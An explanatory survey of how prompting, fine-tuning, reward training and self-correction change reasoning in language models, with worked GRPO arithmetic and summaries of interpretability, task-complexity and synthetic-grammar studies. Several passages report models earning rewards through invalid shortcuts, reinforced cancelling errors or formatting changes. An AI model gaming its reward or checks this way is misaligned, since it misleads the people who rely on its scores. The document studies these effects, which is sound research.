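# How far prompting, fine-tuning and output correction can change reasoning and the use of context in language models

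## What an output-level intervention is and what would count as a change in reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. An output-level intervention changes a model's behaviour through the text it reads or writes. The four kinds are writing a prompt, training the model on example answers, rewarding it for correct answers, and asking it to revise what it has just written. Developers and users change models' behaviour mostly in these ways.

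Each of the four interventions can raise scores on reasoning tests, but researchers dispute what the higher scores mean. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) raises the question of whether reward training imparts new reasoning ability or mainly sharpens the choice among behaviours the model could already produce. The model may also have improved at little beyond problems that resemble its training problems. The same doubts apply to the use of context, meaning whether a model takes account of the information in its prompt. We need to know what each intervention acts on to judge what evidence could settle these questions.

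### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this for every token of the answer. Each pass takes everything the model has written so far as input, so a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, can change the answer by giving later passes intermediate results to use.

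Almost all current models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes the transformer's computation as a running sum. The network holds a list of numbers, the activations, at each token's position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to the list, so the final list is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added. The model computes the next-token probabilities from that sum.

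The computations in the attention and MLP parts depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes new activations for every text.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which may continue a question with an answer or, just as easily, with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Some developers add a stage between pre-training and post-training, typically using higher-quality or instruction-style data that is closer to the tasks that will follow. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) calls this stage mid-training, while other writers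 call it continued pre-training.

### Interventions that leave the weights alone

A prompt changes only the model's activations. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few worked solutions or adds "Let's think step by step". The added words pass through every layer and can affect every later position, but the effect ends with the conversation and the weights stay the same. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompting, which operates only while the model is answering, from training on worked solutions, which is meant to put the behaviour into the weights.

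Asking a model to revise its answer also leaves its weights unchanged. The first answer and the request become part of the text the model reads before it writes a second answer. If the user includes the error message from a failed program, the model has new evidence, but a request that only asks it to look again adds none. Researchers call the latter case intrinsic self-correction, which means revising an answer with no outside information about whether it was wrong.

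Some models also revise their answers without being asked. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model it had trained with rewards for correct answers began to stop partway through a solution, write "wait" and go back over the steps. This revision happens within a single answer, and the company attributes it to the reward training, which does change the model's weights.

### Interventions that change the weights

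Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers token by token. For a question x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises the loss

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, pθ is the probability the model gives to the example's next token given the question and the example's earlier tokens, and E averages over the training set. A token has a loss of 0.69 if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.9. In SFT for reasoning, the example contains the working as well as the answer, and the loss includes every token of the working. The loss does not measure whether the answer is right. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, deliberately put about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers into one of their training sets.

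Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked examples. The model makes its own attempts, an automatic check marks each one, and training raises the probability of those that pass. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took over the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and replaced its learned reward model with a checking function. In the simple form that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives, the quantity to maximise is

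J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(pθ ‖ p₀) ]

The reward r is 1 if the model's answer y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model p₀, usually the model as it was before reward training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of pθ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) over the model's own answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001. In the formula above, an answer that has become a thousand times as probable as it was under the reference model would then add a penalty of about 0.007, against a reward of 1. The company also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 training steps, so the penalty no longer measured drift from the original model.

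A common way of pursuing this objective is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question. Take an invented question. A depot sends out 3 vans with 40 parcels each, and 15 parcels come back; how many did the vans deliver? The answer is 3 × 40 − 15 = 105. The model makes eight attempts, of which two end in 105, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, is

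√[ (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 ] = √0.1875 = 0.433

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes correct attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. It also limits how much shifting any one probability can improve the training objective in a single update.

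If only one of the eight attempts were correct, it would get +2.65, so rare successes weigh more. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes almost nothing to learning, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. This happens often with hard questions, because eight attempts measure a success rate only in steps of one eighth. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine this coarseness in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. A question the model would solve once in a hundred tries yields eight failures 92% of the time.

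GRPO also assigns credit coarsely within an attempt. *FIPO* (2026) notes that it gives every token the same advantage, regardless of what that step contributed. If an attempt reaches 105 through two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both errors with an advantage of +1.73.

### Where a change in the weights lands

The two training objectives depend only on the probabilities of outputs and on the marks those outputs receive. The weights that produce the probabilities run through the whole network, however, and training adjusts them by following the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the objective would change if that weight moved slightly. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers, and it reaches every trainable weight, in early layers as well as late ones. (Developers sometimes freeze most of the weights and train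 a small add-on, in which case only the add-on changes.)

SFT and RLVR are more alike here than their names suggest. Ignoring the drift penalty and details such as scaling for length, the first step of a GRPO update is the same as an SFT step on the model's own eight attempts, with a weight of +1.73 on each of the two correct ones and −0.58 on each of the six wrong ones. The methods differ in who wrote the text and whether failed attempts get negative weight.

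"Output-level" therefore describes where the signal enters, but not how deep its effect goes, because many different changes in the weights would satisfy the same objective. The probability of 105 may rise because the model applies an existing arithmetic routine more reliably, because it has formed a new routine, or because it has learned to multiply and then subtract whenever a question mentions vans and returned parcels. These changes can produce identical results on the training questions. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers try to determine which change took place by testing the model on unfamiliar problems and measuring its activations.

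### Four degrees of transfer

Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from those the intervention used. Suppose developers have trained a model on thousands of parcel questions, each with one multiplication and one subtraction.

The smallest difference from the training examples is a new instance of the same task. For example, if 5 vans carry 32 parcels each and 12 parcels come back in total, 148 were delivered. A model that gets this right has done more than store the training answers, though it may still be following a template.

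Longer or recombined instances are more demanding because each operation is familiar but the number or order of operations is not. For example, there may be three depots, with returned parcels going out again the next day, or the number of vans may have to be worked out from a total of 105 deliveries. Zhang and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions. They represented each problem as a graph of quantities that depend on one another and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pre-trained small models on problems of 2 to 10 operations and tested them on problems of up to 20.

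Transfer to another subject can involve changing only the story around a problem, or moving to a field with different facts and forms of argument. A question about 3 classes of 40 pupils with 15 absent changes the story but keeps the calculation. Zhang and colleagues vary the story systematically, turning the same graph into a story about a zoo or a school. Success on questions in genetics or contract law would be much stronger evidence of a general improvement, because each field has its own facts and forms of argument. Hou and colleagues tested this broader transfer by training models on mathematics and evaluating them on twelve other tasks, in areas such as science, planning and multilingual reasoning.

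Finally, the context may change the right answer. For example, we could add a notice from the depot above the original question: a parcel counts as delivered if the customer refuses it at the door, and customers refused 6 of the 15. The answer is now 111. The subject is the same and the arithmetic is barely harder, but a model with a fixed habit of multiplying and subtracting will still give 105. A prompt can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights. Context reliance is how far the model then answers from the prompt. More context reliance is not always better, because prompts can be wrong.

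Researchers call a problem out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training examples. The four degrees are only loosely ordered, and a model might handle genetics but still fail to use the depot's notice.

Even a large gain on a distant task needs checking before it counts as better reasoning. A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, so Zhang and colleagues parsed each written solution back into a graph and counted it as correct only if both the steps and the final answer matched. The form of the answer can also affect the score. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model that Hou and colleagues used scored 9.2, about the same as guessing. It scored 45.7 after reward training on mathematics and 1.1 after SFT on a stronger model's solutions. The 1.1 is so far below guessing that the marking program probably could not find a valid answer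 in most of the responses. If so, some of the rise to 45.7 may come from answering in the expected form. Scores also depend on the number of tries, so many studies report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### Tools for looking inside a model

The three explanations of the parcel model are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, so some researchers examine the activations directly. Three tools are common in this work.

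A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the number of returned parcels, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because it may have no effect on later layers. Barez and colleagues add that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to read it. They recommend training the same probe on random labels as well. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

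Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones cause a behaviour. For example, one could run the parcel question with 15 returns and again with 20, then copy the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from 105 towards 100, those activations encode the number of returns and the model uses it.

The evidence is causal but local. Other routes may carry the same number, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that published studies often assume there are none without saying so. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot reveal whether an effect would hold if another component changed. This matters for any comparison of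 a model before and after training, where many components change together. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early language model, however, they found that changing an upstream component shifted the downstream component's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, a result they treat as exploratory.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at once. People can often interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, which makes the tool useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. But the dictionary is one possible description among several. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction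 that represents an old feature, which may then appear as new in the dictionary. A feature that appears only after fine-tuning is therefore a candidate explanation for a change in behaviour, and researchers still have to test it by switching it off and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

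## The view that prompting and training bring out abilities the model already has

Researchers who hold this view point out that models train on far more text in pre-training than in post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo3-7B on 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage and used only 45 billion to post-train the whole Olmo3 family. These researchers think that a base model has already learned to reason from its training text but often doesn't reason when someone asks it a question, and that prompting and post-training make it reason more often. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation.

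### From style to reasoning

The best-known form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples and found that it followed instructions well. They inferred that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment, the training that fits a model to its users' wishes, teaches it which formats to use. Lin and colleagues then got a base model to follow instructions without any further training. Their method, URIAL, puts an explanation of the task and a few examples into the prompt.

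Following instructions is largely a matter of style, so reasoning is a harder test of the hypothesis. Its supporters can cite chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps, as Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022. The phrase "Let's think step by step", for example, contains no arithmetic, so a model that reads it and then correctly multiplies 3 by 40 and subtracts 15 must have learned both operations beforehand.

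How much of the gain from post-training a prompt can recover depends on the model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tested the URIAL prompt on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The prompt raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B from 6.6% to 17.7%, while Meta's post-trained chat version reached 32.4%. On the smaller 7B model, the prompt raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat version reached 23.0%. Prompting therefore recovered less than half of the gain from post-training in the 13B model and almost none in the 7B model.

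In 2025 two projects applied the LIMA approach to reasoning. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 1,000 examples of reasoning. They also kept it reasoning by forcing it to write "Wait" at points where it would have stopped. The resulting model rivalled top reasoning models, according to *One Weird Trick for Better Reasoning*. Ye and colleagues also used a small set of examples for LIMO, short for "less is more for reasoning".

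### Task complexity

A thousand examples, a good prompt and a small change to the weights all seem like little, but they have no common unit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure all three in bits. They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. For school maths the inputs are questions, and the function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is then its expected accuracy. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

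C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to be self-contained. To get 90% of school maths questions right, it would need to include everything it uses about language, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use the weights θ of a model without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that performance. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, so some program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable, with a small b and a high δ, to many useful tasks that are complex on their own. The definition sets no thresholds for "small" and "high", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues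 plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The researchers built three kinds of program. One contains a compressed prompt, another contains compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and the third contains a small set of added weights. Each program's length includes the script and its data, but not the standard software libraries. They used the model to compress the text, so text to which the model gives high probability takes few bits. For example, a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit.

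The pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The script alone takes up 3,704 of those bits for the prompting methods, or 2,832 for training on a few examples, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the examples. With a 151-kilobyte program, the same model reached 78.4%.

Post-training shortened the programs further. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and 25 million on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". Programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained version's scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the high scores that pre-training made possible.

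The size of this drop is uncertain because all the lengths are upper bounds, and the researchers may have missed shorter programs for the pre-trained models. The post-training data also included training questions for both GSM8K and IFEval, which they acknowledge could explain part of the effect. Besides changing ease of access, post-training raised the best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the programs they tried brought the pre-trained version to that score.

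### Familiarity with the test

If post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, a fine-tuned model's lead should shrink once the base model has had some training on the same task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested this with two stages of reinforcement learning. The first used a single labelled question to teach the model what kind of answer to give. The second used the benchmark's own questions without the correct answers, and rewarded each attempt that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts.

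Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the originally reported scores, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27.07 percentage points. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same two-stage practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned ones. They found a similar pattern with Llama models.

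The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on answers written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which kept its lead after the practice. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that familiarity with the task does not explain.

"Familiarity" may be the wrong word for what the base model gained, because the practice was itself reinforcement learning on maths problems and could have taught it the same things that the other groups' training had taught their models. Wang and Heckel did rule out overfitting to particular questions. When the model practised on one half of a benchmark and was tested on the other, the scores were nearly the same. The majority reward is better evidence for elicitation. It favours the answer the model already gives most often, so it is unlikely to teach a model to solve problems it almost always gets wrong.

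### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced training with guessing. They added small random numbers to all the weights of a pre-trained model and checked whether it did better on a task. They define the density of solutions as the probability that such a change raises the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here ε is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in these measurements, and δ is now a density rather than a target score. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the density rose steadily with size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gan and Isola call the surroundings of a large model a thicket because improved versions are common there.

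RandOpt turns this into a training method. It tries thousands of random changes to a model, keeps the 50 versions that score best on a small training set, and has them vote on each new question. With equal computation for training, it mostly matched or beat standard methods, including GRPO, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The comparison with GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning method, gives RandOpt an advantage, because the models trained with those two gave a single answer without a vote. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, RandOpt brought Olmo3-7B-Instruct to 70% in 3.2 minutes on a large cluster. GRPO and two other methods reached about 79% when they also used voting.

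These results are striking because so little information about the task enters the model. Picking one random change out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and picking 50 takes at most about 615. The method doesn't train the weights on any worked solutions. It also needs a good starting point, and it failed on a model without pre-training and on GPT-2, a small early model. This is what one would expect if models gain most of the ability during pre-training.

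Part of the gain, however, came from better formatting of answers. Gan and Isola checked which of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers on GSM8K had become correct. On 19.0% of the test questions, the original model had already found the right number but written it in a form that the marking program rejected. On another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the new one right. The individual changes that helped most on one task also tended to hurt performance on others, so the existence of many helpful changes does not mean that reasoning in general is easy to improve.

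The density measurements come from instruction-tuned models, which had already had some post-training, although RandOpt also improved the Olmo3-7B base model. Good changes can be hard to pick out even when they are common. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař searched for them in a much smaller space of possible changes and found that the outcome depended heavily on how he chose among the candidates. Gan and Isola leave open how far their method can go beyond the base model's abilities.

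### The first words of an answer

The most direct evidence for elicitation comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026), which fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with a paragraph break, then "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

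The researchers chose the openings without using correct answers. For each model, they listed 20 openings it was already likely to write, sampled 16 answers per opening on each of 30 problems, and chose the opening after which the answers agreed with each other most. Longer answers do not explain the gain. Starting with "Okay" increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers twice as long as those starting with "Okay" and made the model score lower than it did with no fixed opening.

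To find out whether reinforcement learning does the same thing, they split the probability of a response into two factors. For a question x, an opening c and a continuation y,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Training can make a good opening more likely, or it can change how the model continues from an opening. In the paper's training runs, it mostly made good openings more likely. The probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo3-7B, and that of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. After the first two positions, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. When the base version of Olmo3-7B continued an opening written by the trained model, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

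The openings have their effect because of the training data. In Olmo3's mid-training data, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions generated by a model. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and repeated the mid-training. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the same opening after training on the unedited data. When they also edited the data so that "Okay" introduced questions instead of solutions, accuracy with "Okay" fell to 0.2%.

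They then did the same with an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data. Accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, while "Think step by step" gave 15% on the same edited data. These scores are low, but they suggest that a chain-of-thought prompt may work partly because of the documents its words usually appear in, not only because of what the words mean.

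Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. They studied reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and longer post-training pipelines may add abilities that no opening brings out. They also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits earlier reports that Llama models gain little from reinforcement learning.

### Objections from fine-tuning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that fine-tuning can keep improving a model beyond the first few examples. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising as a power of the number of examples. In Llama-3 models, formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes continued to fall with more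 examples.

The kind of training example also mattered. Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's maths answers 84.4% of the time. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which relied on judgements of open-ended answers.

They also tested the use of context, with questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. Given the relevant event in its prompt, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. A version trained on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71% correctly. A version trained on the LIMA examples answered 48%, so learning to answer in an orderly way accounts for some of the improvement but not most of it.

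Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that Lambert (2025) makes a similar objection about how much training it takes before performance levels off. They reply that their definition includes the target score, and that some tasks may need a great deal of information to reach very high scores. This is a fair defence of the new definition, but it gives up the claim, refuted by Raghavendra and colleagues, that a small number of examples is enough to reach a model's best performance. Still, the rising curves do not show whether the model learned anything new, since fewer reasoning errors could also mean that it uses an old skill more reliably.

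Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a model can gain it by changing only its final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities. They kept the rest of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained this layer to imitate the chat version. This removed unsafe and toxic answers completely, but recovered an average of only 58% of the improvement on GSM8K. In one example, the altered model set out a bakery bill correctly, then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. They conclude that the remaining gap reflects deeper abilities to reason and to combine information from the context.

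Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the final layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to that layer. The two groups measure different things. A prompt of only a few hundred bits changes the activations in every layer. An adaptation can therefore contain little information and still alter much of what the network computes, so the finding of Chen and colleagues is compatible with short programs.

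### From little information to nothing new

Examples that compress to 1,500 bits cannot contain the English language and the rules of arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must already have had in its weights nearly all the knowledge it used to reach 72.2%. This does not show that adaptation never creates a new ability, because program length measures how much one has to specify, not how much computation follows. The rules of chess and a learning algorithm fit into a short program, and DeepMind's AlphaZero used them to become one of the strongest chess players in the world by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Chess at that level is therefore a simple task by this measure, even though the random weights could not already play it.

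Any argument about reinforcement learning that rests on the amount of information in the feedback has the same problem. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions yield at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, however much the training changes the model. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on partly pre-trained models matched supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K without showing the models any worked solutions. The training may have brought out reasoning the models already had, or built it from their own successful attempts.

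Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the length of the finished program, not the search that produced it. If they train a small set of added weights on 395,000 maths examples, the program's length includes the weights but not the examples. Other kinds of evidence bear more directly on whether an ability is new. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mainly favours solutions the base model could already produce. The title of Venhoff (2025), *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, states a similar conclusion about the mechanisms inside the model.

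A model may have acquired an ability it "already has" during mid-training. Olmo3's base model had seen many synthetic reasoning traces at that stage and learned to predict them token by token, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The opening-token experiment therefore shows reinforcement learning bringing out behaviour that these examples had strengthened, which makes it poor evidence that training on example answers cannot build reasoning. Mid-training is not the whole explanation, because "Okay" already improved accuracy before that stage, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had not yet reached it. Microsoft AI (2026) excluded text generated by language models from the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1 as far as it could. The company says that in the reinforcement learning stage "we teach the model to reason and respond". That is a description and not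 a test, but a base model without synthetic reasoning traces would be a better subject for the opening-token experiment than Olmo3.

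## The view that training on outputs can build new reasoning procedures

Some researchers think post-training can give a model reasoning procedures that the base model lacked. In their view, a model that knows the separate steps of a task can learn to combine them into a new procedure when it is rewarded for correct answers. This is hard to test on an ordinary model, because its pre-training data may already contain the procedure. These researchers therefore work mostly with invented tasks, and either teach an existing model the separate steps or train a small model from scratch on data they generate.

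### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g turns that into "cbaa". They first made sure that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could apply each function separately, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combine two functions. The model learned to solve combinations it had not been trained on, including longer ones. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 30% on problems with three functions, and to 15% on problems with four.

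The results depended heavily on what the model practised. In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that rewarding the model for using single functions made it better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. Next-token training on the same data did not teach this either. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, where a memorised list of string combinations would not have helped. The model had never practised combinations in that task, but it did need to know the separate steps already.

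### A grammar with known training data

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object to the string experiments because a large pre-trained model may have learned to apply one function after another from its pre-training text, in which case reward training only strengthened the habit. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three replacement strings of two to six letters. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction turns the string back into the letter. No two letters share a string, so every contraction has only one possible result.

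The pre-training data consisted of random sequences of steps. Each step applied one rule to expand or contract the word that the previous step had produced. The researchers generated all of this data, so they know it contained no demonstrations of longer steps.

In reward training, the model was given a word made by expanding a single letter several times. It had to contract the word back to that letter, writing out each step. It received a reward of 1 if the steps were in the right format, each began where the last one ended, and the final letter was correct. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so the model could earn it with an invalid shortcut.

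The model had 256 tokens for each solution. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit. Such a solution is one step too long at level 2 and two steps too long at level 3, and the levels go up to 5. Solving the harder problems therefore requires steps that each apply several rules. The training problems came from levels 1 to 3, with 60% from level 1.

Before reward training, with 1,024 tries at each problem, the model solved 62.5% of the test problems at level 1, three of 16 at level 2, one of 16 at level 3, and none of the 32 at levels 4 and 5. After reward training, it reliably solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 tries, although it had never practised on them. Its earlier failure at levels 4 and 5 was partly due to the token limit. It had seen every rule it needed but had no room to apply them one at a time, so reward training must have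 given it a shorter method.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found that method by checking every step of the successful solutions against the grammar. Early in training, the model mostly improved at single contractions. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly used what they call macro contractions, which combine several contractions into one step. In one of their examples, the grammar allows ae to contract to c, and bc to contract to a. A model that applies one rule at a time rewrites bae as bc and then bc as a, while the macro rewrites bae directly as a. The macro is valid because it gives the same result as the two single steps, but the pre-training data never contained it because the grammar has no single rule that contracts bae to a.

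Macros overtook single contractions at about iteration 12,500. Later the model also began to make independent contractions at the same time, for example rewriting dffae as bc by contracting dff to b and ae to c. It discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a set of rules that it applied to new problems.

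### Why imitation copies invalid shortcuts

The researchers compared reward training with rejection fine-tuning, which samples attempts at the same problems, discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce the successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and the gap between the two methods was widest on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning tried plenty of shortcuts, so its problem was not a lack of exploration, but many of those shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar.

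The failed attempts explain the difference. Suppose that n of the G attempts at one problem succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Under GRPO, the advantage of a success is √((G − n)/n), and that of a failure is −√(n/(G − n)). With two correct attempts out of eight, these are the +1.73 and −0.58 from the parcel example. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the step gives

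√(n(G − n)) · [ k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) ]

GRPO therefore encourages a step only if it is more common among the successes than among the failures. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and four of the six failures. The advantages of those five outputs sum to 1.73 − 4 × 0.577 = −0.58, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning keeps only the two successes and trains the model to reproduce both in full, including the shortcut.

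This calculation leaves out the drift penalty and the limit on each update, so it gives only the direction of the change. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that the two methods would push the model in the same direction with unlimited attempts and very small updates. GRPO's advantage comes from the small number of attempts at each problem. This advantage is not a reason to avoid fine-tuning on solutions whose every step someone has checked.

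### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

A macro in the grammar is a fixed string, so the small model might have memorised the rewrites that earned rewards. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false variables through gates such as AND (∧), OR (∨) and XOR (⊕, true when exactly one input is true). They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each token does and how to remove one gate at a time. Next, they trained it with GRPO, rewarding the final answer and setting a limit of 128 tokens.

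The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 tries. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 tries at the four harder levels, which had 40 circuits each. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro and contained no invalid steps.

Variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model could not reuse a memorised string. The table shows how often the model correctly applied each of four simplifications on test circuits where that simplification was possible. None of the four appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

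| Simplification | Required during reward training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, the part in brackets is always false or always true, so the model can drop it. In the third, the model extended this simplification to a gate combination it had not needed in training. The model never used the fourth, known as absorption, which works for a different reason.

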